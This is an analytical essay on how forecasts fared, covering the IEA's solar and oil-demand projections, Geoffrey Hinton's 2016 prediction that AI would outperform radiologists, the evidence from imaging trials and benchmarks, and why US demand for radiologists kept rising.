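The International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2010 outlook projected that the world would add less than 10 GW of solar capacity a year, bringing the total to about 85 GW by 2017. The German broadcaster DW reported that the total that year was about 400 GW, and the world added 98.9 GW in 2017 alone. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook showed annual additions declining steadily until 2035. Additions were about 600 GW in 2025, according to IEA figures in Daily Sabah's *IEA 2026 Review* (2026).

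The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted each outlook's solar projection on one graph with the actual figures. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then projected that annual additions would stay at about that level. When installations grew instead, the next outlook made the same assumption from a higher starting point.

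Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland studied every edition of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. They found that the agency's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, but its projections for solar power, a young and fast-growing technology, had been much too low.

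The three researchers have made their own bold forecast that the world will be adding 1,000 GW of solar power a year at some point between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s. They put additions in 2024 at 593 GW. If that figure and the one for 2025 count panels in the same way, additions hardly grew in 2025, so the researchers' forecast could be wrong even though their criticism of past forecasts was right.

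### The learning curve

Many forecasters underestimated solar power because they underestimated how fast it would get cheaper. A learning curve describes a cost that falls by a steady share each time total output to date doubles. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. If *r* is the share by which the cost falls with each doubling:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^(number of doublings)

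Suppose that a solar panel costs $100 and *r* is 20%, a typical estimate for the technology. The panel costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. The cost depends on the number of doublings rather than the number of years, so it can fall quickly for a new technology, whose small total doubles quickly.

The formula also shows how underestimating installations leads a modeller to overestimate the cost of panels. The world had about 40 GW of solar power in 2010. Under the IEA's projection of 85 GW by 2017, capacity would have doubled just over once, and the $100 panel would have cost about $78. Capacity actually reached 400 GW, which is 3.3 doublings and implies a cost of about $48. The high cost estimate will then seem to confirm that few people will install panels.

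*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), by Rupert Way and colleagues, compares 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power with actual costs. The projections came from the large computer models that researchers use to study climate policy. On average, they had costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had costs falling by more than 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

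A learning curve would have done much better, though it would also have been too cautious. Growth from 40 GW to about 700 GW is a little over four doublings, so a 20% fall in cost with each doubling gives a total fall of about 60%. But the forecaster would have needed to know in 2010 how many panels the world would install, which the IEA got wrong.

Costs do not always fall with experience. American nuclear plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt as those begun ten years earlier, although the industry had far more experience by then. Gielecki and Hewlett point out that companies custom-built most US reactors, and took so long to build each one that they could not easily apply its lessons to the next. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers to similar designs, so manufacturers can quickly put improvements into use. A forecaster who assumes that costs will fall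 with experience needs evidence that they have done so for that technology.

### Scenarios or forecasts

pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reports that the IEA answers its critics by saying its outlooks are scenarios, not forecasts. On this view, a scenario was not wrong if governments adopted stronger policies than it assumed.

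The defence has some merit, because policy affects the figures. After the United States changed its policies in 2025, the IEA's main scenario had 30% less renewable capacity there in 2035 than the previous year's scenario, according to New Energy World. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) says that wind and solar power will probably need sustained policy support to keep growing as fast as they have.

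But the agency also publishes medium-term outlooks that it does call forecasts, and those were too low as well. In 2016 it raised its medium-term forecast for renewables by 13%. The Energy Watch Group, a long-standing critic quoted by RenewEconomy, calculated that this still implied solar installations would peak that year, which they did not. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) shows that the agency's forecast for 2021, published that year, was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made 12 months earlier. Part of the gap arose because the agency had expected the pandemic to do more damage. The largest revision so far came in late 2022 and made the forecast 76% higher than two years before, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*.

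Policy assumptions are an even weaker excuse for the agency's most ambitious scenario, which works backwards from net-zero emissions by 2050 and assumes whatever policies are needed. Lopez and colleagues point out that in the 2022 version, annual solar additions never exceed 657 GW, which they reach in 2040. The world came within 10% of that in 2024, with much weaker policies.

The agency's solar projections were repeatedly too low for two decades. Surprises in policy alone would probably have made some of them too high, which suggests that the agency's assumptions about cost and growth were at fault too. The agency has improved since about 2019, when, according to pv magazine, it began to take solar power seriously. The IEA's latest medium-term forecast, in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025), is that the world's renewable capacity will more than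 double by 2030.

### The forecast of a peak in oil demand

Peak oil demand is the point at which oil use reaches its maximum because buyers want less, not because supply runs short, as people once feared. The main reason to expect it is the spread of electric cars. Electric vehicles replaced about 1.7 million barrels a day of oil use in 2025, and the IEA expects them to replace 5 million by 2030, according to S&P Global's *Global oil shock offers boost for EV switching, fossil phaseout* (2026). That is an average increase of about 0.7 million barrels a day each year, which would stop total demand from growing if it would otherwise have grown by less than that.

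In the IEA's 2024 outlook, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. The 2025 outlook brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which the agency had last used in 2019. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) compares the scenario's figures with OPEC's.

| Outlook | Peak in oil demand | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| IEA 2025, Stated Policies Scenario | About 2030 | 102 at the peak |
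| IEA 2025, Current Policies Scenario | None by 2050 | 105 in 2035, 113 in 2050 |
| OPEC, 2025 | None by 2050 | 123 in 2050 |
| OPEC, 2026 | None by 2050 | 124 in 2050 |

The IEA's Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in force. Its Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have put forward but not yet made law, though it leaves out their "aspirational goals", according to the IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*. Electric cars make up half of all car sales in 2035 in the Stated Policies Scenario but level off at about 40% in the Current Policies Scenario. In The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025), Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, says the agency does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

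The agency was under pressure to change its outlook. A committee of the US House of Representatives had pressed for the return of the Current Policies Scenario. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the projections of a peak "nonsensical". RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, notes that the United States is the agency's largest funder. The agency said it was worth revisiting the scenario now that the pandemic was over. The available evidence can't show how much the pressure influenced the agency.

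The National Center for Energy Analytics (2026), an American think tank, had complained that every scenario in the 2024 outlook assumed countries would carry out their plans for an energy transition. It was right that none showed what would happen if governments did nothing new. But it went too far in treating the Stated Policies Scenario as a list of hopes, because the agency counts only plans backed by firm policies. The Current Policies Scenario isn't neutral either, because it in effect assumes that governments everywhere will drop the policies they are still preparing.

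The return of the old scenario changed the headlines more than it changed the agency's estimates. In the Stated Policies Scenario, demand still peaks around 2030, and the figure for 2035 is only 1.3 million barrels a day higher than in the previous year's report, according to S&P Global. The scenarios with and without a peak differ by about 3 million barrels a day or slightly more in 2035. That is only a few per cent of total demand, so a forecaster could get the quantity almost right and still be wrong about the peak.

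In June 2026, OPEC raised its own estimate of oil demand in 2050, and it sees "no peak in oil demand on the horizon", according to the oil-industry newsletter MEES (2026). OPEC's members sell oil and so have an interest in that view, while the IEA's members mostly buy oil. Part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from definitions, because OPEC's oil figures include biofuels and those in the IEA's outlook do not.

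### The Hormuz crisis and the 2026 outlook

The 2026 war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf. According to the IEA's summary of its 2024 outlook, the agency had warned that the risk of disruption was high and noted that about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait. It identified the right place but gave no date or probability.

By May 2026 the agency expected oil demand to fall by 420,000 barrels a day that year, to 104 million, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026). Its forecast before the war was 1.3 million barrels a day higher. These monthly figures include biofuels, so the 104 million doesn't mean demand has passed the outlook's peak of 102 million.

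People disagree about whether the shock will bring the peak forward. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Inside Climate News (*Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*) that the shock had frightened governments and consumers enough to change their behaviour, and would probably hasten the decline. The IEA expects many countries to turn to electricity for security. But it has also warned of an oil surplus of up to 4 million barrels a day from late 2026, according to Argus Media, and cheap oil would give countries less reason to switch.

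The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, does not settle the question. In the Carbon Brief article *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, Evans (2026) reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. The agency added a separate case in which countries respond more strongly to the crisis and oil and gas decline more steeply. It also thinks global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. In *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, Beer (2026) found only small reductions in fossil fuel demand in four of the outlook's five possible futures.

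If the danger to shipping lasts, the world's need for oil through the Strait of Hormuz could fall from 20 million barrels a day to under 2 million by 2035, according to the new IEA outlook reported in Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). World oil use need not fall by as much, because importers can also buy oil from elsewhere and exporters can send it by other routes.

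The IEA's forecast that oil demand will peak by 2030 is unresolved. Even in 2030 nobody will be sure, because a later year could set a new record. Oil demand fell after the price rise of 1979 but later climbed past its old level, so an observer in 1985 could easily have mistaken 1979 for the final peak. If 2025 turns out to be the highest year, the IEA will have been roughly right about the date, but a war that none of its scenarios included will have been part of the cause.

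## Hinton's 2016 forecast: does AI read scans better than radiologists?

Geoffrey Hinton's famous forecast overestimated a technology, whereas the IEA spent two decades underestimating one that was improving quickly. In 2016 he said that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would soon do better than radiologists. He had spent much of his career developing the method, so he knew more about his subject than most forecasters do.

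### The remark in Toronto

Hinton made the remark on 27 October 2016 at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a conference organised by Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto programme for start-ups. He sat on a panel with three other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. According to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), about 600 people attended, including executives, investors and government officials.

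Hinton compared radiologists to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists now because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He then added, as quoted in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Later accounts often leave out Hinton's ten-year figure. *Artificial Intelligence*, a medical article about breast imaging, quotes the rest of the passage, with "self-evident" in place of "completely obvious". 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline begins "Hinton was wrong!", mentions only the five-year figure. A fair test needs both deadlines, October 2021 and 27 October 2026.

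If AI might take ten years to outperform radiologists, it wasn't completely obvious that it would do so within five. Perhaps Hinton was nearly sure of ten and thought five likely, but he gave no probabilities. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, calls the statement's confidence "extraordinary" and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

Gans separates Hinton's forecast, that AI would take over the diagnostic work, from his advice that medical schools stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could do, but whether the advice was good also depended on how many scans doctors order and what else radiologists do, which he had no special knowledge of. The advice could therefore be bad even if the forecast came true.

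### Why a scan looked like an easy problem

Hinton had good reason to be optimistic. In 2012 he and two students won ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. Their network's five best guesses did not include the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks missed fewer than 5%, about as few as a practised person. Google had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by 2016, according to Fortune.

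Hinton expected machines to beat radiologists because the machines would get more experience, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, 250 days a year, for 30 years will see 375,000 scans. A computer can go through that many far faster, and every copy of the program benefits.

But a network of that kind learned only from examples that somebody had labelled. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but labelling a scan takes a doctor's time. Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, says that developing a system for one disease usually takes about two years and depends heavily on hand-labelled scans (澎湃新闻, *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*, 2026). Hospitals had millions of scans, but few were in a form that a network could learn from.

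Scans are also harder to read than photographs. A CT scan of the abdomen, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays, contains hundreds of slices. The organs overlap, and many have similar densities. There may be no abnormalities or several, and they may be tiny.

When someone at the conference asked Hinton what researchers might discover next, he suggested that they might get better at using huge networks on relatively small datasets. Medicine needed that advance, and his forecast about radiologists more or less depended on it, though he mentioned it only as a possibility.

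Earlier software had also disappointed. In the early 2000s many clinics bought programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast-screening X-rays), but they marked far too many. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of community clinics in which the software did not improve accuracy and made some measures worse. Deep learning is a much better method, but this history could have led someone in 2016 to expect delays.

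### Systems for a single disease

Researchers usually describe the accuracy of such systems with a number called the AUC. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Early results on mammograms seemed to support Hinton's forecast. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a commercial system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test cases, without using the women's earlier mammograms. That made it slightly better than a typical radiologist.

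Tests on prepared sets of cases overstate how well AI does against radiologists. In these studies, the average AUC was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening programmes, the two performed about equally. Radiologists taking a prepared test know that no patient depends on their answers, and they often have less information than they would at work.

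Five years after Hinton's forecast, a team in Britain tested a commercial AI system on part of the examination that radiologists there must pass before they can practise independently. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) opens with the forecast. Candidates get 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and must report at least 27 correctly. The system passed two of ten mock examinations, even after the team left out the images it had not been designed to read. Radiologists who had recently passed the real examination passed four on average. They were about 85% accurate, and the system was about 80% accurate.

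Performance also tended to fall when a system moved to a new hospital. A network learns any feature that separates sick from healthy patients in its training images, including features unrelated to disease. If a hospital uses its portable scanner mostly for very ill patients, a network can score well by recognising images from that scanner. At other hospitals, that clue is missing or misleading. A new machine may also produce slightly different images, and a new population may have different diseases. Scientist Live's *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test* lists scanners, scanning methods, patients and institutions as sources of trouble, and the problem persists in newer models.

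Ciurescu and colleagues measured how much AI's results vary in mammography. They found 26 suitable studies, none published before 2019. In the 14 that gave an AUC for AI alone, covering 1.2 million examinations, the average was 0.89. But they calculated that a new screening programme could expect an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and concluded that each programme has to test a system on its own patients first. Later studies also did not tend to report higher accuracy, which is surprising given how fast AI was advancing in other fields.

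The AUC doesn't show how many cancers a system misses at the setting a clinic would use. That takes sensitivity, the share of cancers the reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women the reader clears. The table compares the pooled result for AI with radiologists' results from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of about 258,000 mammograms.

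| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, nine studies | 73.3% | 92.4% |
| One radiologist, Denmark | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| Two radiologists, Denmark | 73.9% | 97.9% |

On these figures, AI alone caught about as many cancers as two radiologists together, but it would have raised about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, against 21 for the pair. The comparison is rough because the women and the methods differed, and because radiologists and AI can both catch more cancers by accepting more false alarms. Still, the figures don't suggest that AI alone had clearly overtaken the doctors.

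Some narrow systems do things that radiologists can't. DAMO's PANDA (2023) looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where the tumours are so faint that radiologists hardly try to find them. Among 20,530 patients, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on AI in practice comes from a trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would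 read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

The team's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Some grow quickly after a clear mammogram, and others are ones the readers missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
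| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The trial found 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

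ecancer also gives two earlier results from the same trial, 29% more cancers found at screening and 44% less reading for radiologists. The saving follows almost directly from the design. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist. That makes about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer. The first analysis, after 80,033 women, had been less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the rates as 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women and notes that the difference just missed statistical significance.

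Screening programmes elsewhere have had similar results. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. In Denmark it rose from 7.0 to 8.2, and false alarms fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or their doctors may account for some of the gain. Ciurescu and colleagues give the Swedish trial the most weight for that reason.

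The women joined the trial just before and after Hinton's five-year date, so it tested AI from about the time his forecast was for. For most women, one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, so the software added at least as much as a second radiologist. That is an impressive result for AI, but not quite what Hinton forecast, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

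### General AI models on hard cases

Most people now use AI through general models that answer questions about anything, including a photograph of their own X-ray. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) to test such models on 50 difficult cases. The cases came from several kinds of scan, and an expert should be able to diagnose each one from the image. The lab kept the cases private, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

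| Test | Radiologists | Trainees | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE, September 2025 | 83% | 45% | 30% (GPT-5) |
| Same cases, later update | 83% | 45% | 51% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| RadLE 2.0, points out of 2,000 | 988.7 | not given | 758 |

The update comes from CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The lab ran 16 models on the revised test's 200 cases. According to The Decoder, each model must rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". The lab added both features because many models give wrong findings with full confidence, which is dangerous if a doctor or patient believes them.

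The best model scored about a third as high as the radiologists in the first round, three-fifths as high in the second and three-quarters as high on the new test. The new test is scored differently, so the three figures don't form a proper trend. Even so, the gap has clearly narrowed, though general models were still behind specialists when the new test came out.

The lab chose cases that radiologists often struggle with, and describes the set as biased that way. A model that does badly on them might do well on everyday scans, most of which are simpler. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, went further and tested seven leading systems on the cases of 32 real patients, each containing something known to defeat a reader who relies on familiar patterns. Their main finding was that the models stop reading an image once they have found one thing wrong. Radiologists make the same mistake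 often enough to have a name for it, "satisfaction of search". The abstract gives no scores for doctors on the same cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors do better.

### A system for the whole abdomen

The strongest evidence for Hinton's forecast was published on 18 September 2026, 39 days before the latest date he had given. DAMO Academy and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University described a system called DAMO RADAR in *Science*. It reads CT scans of the abdomen taken with contrast dye and checks 18 organs for 146 conditions. Earlier systems mostly needed a separate model for each disease.

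Labels were scarce, so RADAR's designers used the reports that radiologists had already written. The system learned which features of a scan go with which words in its report. This method worked poorly on a whole abdomen at once, because a small lesion is hard to detect among so much normal tissue and the model relies on shortcuts. According to 新智元, the team found a solution by watching radiologists, who went through the abdomen organ by organ. RADAR therefore first locates each organ and then matches it with the part of the report that describes it. To test for a condition, it compares the organ's image with two phrases, one describing the condition as present and the other as absent.

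The team tested it in several ways:

- On 39,160 examinations from ordinary hospital work, the average AUC across the 146 conditions was 0.913.
- At eight other hospitals, each with data on between 68 and 136 of the conditions, it was about 0.895.
- On 27,267 emergency scans covering 17 acute conditions, it was 0.904, although the team had not trained it for emergencies.
- For four cancers confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue, it ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.

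RADAR performed only slightly worse at other hospitals, which suggests that it handles a change of hospital better than earlier systems did. The scans from those hospitals came from past records, though, so this is not yet a test on new patients.

RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals also read scans of the same 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of the radiologists. According to 澎湃新闻, the group had 11 senior and 15 junior radiologists, and the three who beat RADAR were all senior. When the radiologists used RADAR's suggestions, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they needed 30.7% less time per scan.

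The radiologists lacked much of the information they would normally have, such as the patient's symptoms, medical history and laboratory results. RADAR lacked it too, but doctors probably lose more without it. The average AUC is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a system would raise. If a system checked a healthy patient for 146 conditions and wrongly flagged each of them 2% of the time, it would raise about three false alarms per scan, which a radiologist would then have to work through.

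Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, found the results hard to believe until a second test gave similar figures. She now wants her doctors to read each scan themselves before they look at RADAR's answer. She worries that young radiologists who can write reports like a senior doctor's with RADAR's help will return to their old level without it.

Like RADAR, Merlin is a general system for scans. This CT model from a team at Stanford University matched or beat specialist models on every task in its evaluation, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*. The team still wants to improve it at harder tasks such as writing radiology reports.

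### What regulators allow

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI devices for radiology, more than for any other medical specialty. The number reflects how active the industry is but is a poor measure of accuracy. Most makers obtained clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not require it to outperform a doctor.

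Most of the devices look for one finding in one kind of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. A maker who retrains a model may also need new approval for it, which slows improvement. Carey, in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*, reports a similar complaint from radiologists at New York University, Harvard and the University of Texas, who wrote that a radiologist using such narrow tools still has to review every patient's examination.

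Very few AI systems are allowed to report on scans without a doctor. The clearest example is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which received European certification in 2022, within a year of Hinton's first date. It reports alone only on chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence, and the rest go to a radiologist. These are the easiest cases in one kind of examination.

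### Three meanings of "do better"

Hinton didn't say what deep learning would do better at, and the verdict depends on it.

If Hinton meant spotting a particular disease, the forecast came true for some diseases and not others. Mammography software did better than the average radiologist in prepared tests, but only about as well as the doctors in real screening programmes. By October 2026, systems such as PANDA found cancers on scans where doctors could barely see them. In breast screening, where the evidence is best, AI has proved useful alongside radiologists, but studies of AI on its own don't clearly show that it does better than they do.

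Reading a whole scan and finding everything wrong with it is much harder. No system could do this at a radiologist's level in 2021. By the ten-year date RADAR had come close for one type of scan, though it checks a fixed list of conditions and the contest involved only 300 patients. Nobody had shown the same for scans in general, and the general AI models that could attempt any image still did worse than experts on hard cases. The forecast therefore failed under this interpretation too, but at ten years it missed by much less than people who quote it as a joke tend to assume.

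If Hinton's forecast was about the radiologist's job, it was wrong, because interpreting images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time and no AI system does the rest.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, which is a fair description of the evidence on whole scans. His claim that he meant only image analysis is less convincing, because better image analysis would be a reason to stop training radiologists only if it were most of the job. In a June 2026 interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled the forecast differently, saying he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading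 scans after about five years. That goes further than what he said in Toronto.

A month after the conference, the radiologist Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the Radiological Society of North America that AI would strengthen the profession rather than make it obsolete (RSNA, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016). The Swedish trial looks very much like what he described. Dreyer had the advantage of knowing what radiologists do, and his forecast was also easier to get right than Hinton's, which required AI to outperform radiologists and not just be useful.

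## Why the demand for radiologists rose

American hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. Ten years later, the country had more radiologists than in 2016, they were paid more, and employers still advertised thousands of vacancies.

### The American workforce since 2016

Medical graduates in the United States compete for specialist training places, called residencies, in a yearly national round known as the Match. The NRMP runs the Match, and its *Results and Data 2016 Main Residency Match* (2016) covers the round of March 2016, seven months before Hinton spoke. AuntMinnie (2026) gives the figures for March 2026. The table also includes average pay and a Yale team's count of practising radiologists, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

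| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,133 (2016) | 1,239 (2026) |
| Places filled | 1,088 (2016) | 1,214 (2026) |
| Average pay | About $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |

All counts of practising radiologists have risen, but by different amounts. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, puts the growth over the last ten years at about 10%. The American College of Radiology puts it at 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

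Training places in diagnostic radiology grew by about 9% in ten years. Interventional radiologists, who use scans to guide needles and catheters, got their own residency only in 2016, and its places grew from 14 to 238. Many of those doctors would once have trained in diagnostic radiology first, so some of this growth comes from doctors taking a different training route. The Yale team counted both kinds and found 33% more places in 2025 than in 2010, but only 12% more radiologists in 2022. Part of that gap exists because anyone who won a place after 2017 was still in training in 2022.

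The 2015 pay figure is calculated from Mousa's report, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, that pay had risen by 48% to $520,000. The latest figure comes from a Medscape survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same years, so radiologists' real pay rose by about a fifth.

Vacancies are harder to count. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* found only 1,930 on the American College of Radiology's job board. Surveys suggest that the shortage is real. About 69% of radiologists said in 2023 that their organisation was understaffed, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

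Part of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving the profession. ACR reports that the share who leave each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of 38,000, that increase means more than 500 additional radiologists leave each year, and hospitals would have to replace them even if the number of scans did not grow.

Journalists often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, while using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology (Stempniak, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The clinic shows that a hospital can adopt AI and hire radiologists at the same time, but it isn't typical, because its radiology staff grew several times faster than the profession did.

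Some articles about Hinton's forecast cite figures for radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners but don't interpret the images. The headline of Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets the forecast beside a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco area, though Hinton had said nothing about technologists. Their shortage limits how many scans hospitals can perform, so if anything it reduces demand for radiologists. Nationally, 19.4% of technologist posts in CT were vacant in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments*.

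### Scans, minutes and radiologists

The number of radiologists that a country needs follows from simple arithmetic:

radiologists needed = scans × minutes per scan ÷ minutes each radiologist works

Rough American figures show how it works. Rad AI, which sells report-writing software, expects its products to cover more than 80 million examinations a year and calls that 20% of the US market, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). That implies about 400 million examinations in total. Suppose that each takes ten minutes of a radiologist's time and that a radiologist works 1,750 hours, or 105,000 minutes, a year. The country then needs 400 million × 10 ÷ 105,000, or about 38,000 radiologists, which is close to the real number. (Ten minutes is an assumption that makes the total come out right.)

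If AI cuts the time per scan by a third while the number of scans grows by half, radiologists read 600 million scans at 6.7 minutes each. That is the same 4 billion minutes of work as before, so the country still needs 38,000 radiologists. If scans grew by only a fifth, it would need about 30,500.

AI that reads images speeds up only the reading. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and deciding how to scan. If AI cuts the reading time by a third, it saves radiologists only 1.2 of every ten minutes they work. The table shows how many radiologists the country would need for 600 million scans, assuming the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans.

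| Share of a radiologist's time spent reading | AI cuts reading time by a third | AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 50,300 | 36,600 |
| 90% | 40,000 | 5,700 |
| 100% | 38,100 | 0 |

If AI did all the reading, the country would still need almost as many radiologists as it has now if reading takes 36% of their time, but very few if it takes 90%. The true share is uncertain. One reader of Mousa's article objected that a study of hospital staff in 2012 may not represent the profession, since many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read. If such radiologists are common, the true share is higher than 36% and the profession is much more exposed to AI.

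Joshua Gans, the economist who was in the audience in Toronto, looked at the other tasks soon after Hinton spoke. He recalls that in their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors listed five tasks that would remain for people, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do them. Their forecast was more careful than Hinton's and has held up.

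### Why there are more scans

Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3% a year, according to figures in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. The ageing population is one cause, because older people need more scans, but its effect is probably modest. Iversen (2025), in *US radiologist shortage poised to continue through 2055*, reports a projection that imaging will grow by 16.9% to 26.9% between 2023 and 2055, depending on the type of scan, which is less than 1% a year. Even if population growth and ageing accounted for all of that growth, they would explain less than a quarter of the recent annual rise in caseloads, although ageing may be adding more now than it will on average over the three decades.

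The more popular explanation is elastic demand, meaning that doctors order more scans when scans get cheaper or quicker. Mousa's evidence comes from the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive at plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT. For American emergency patients who went home, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments digitised. Scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa found no radiologists who lost their jobs because of the switch.

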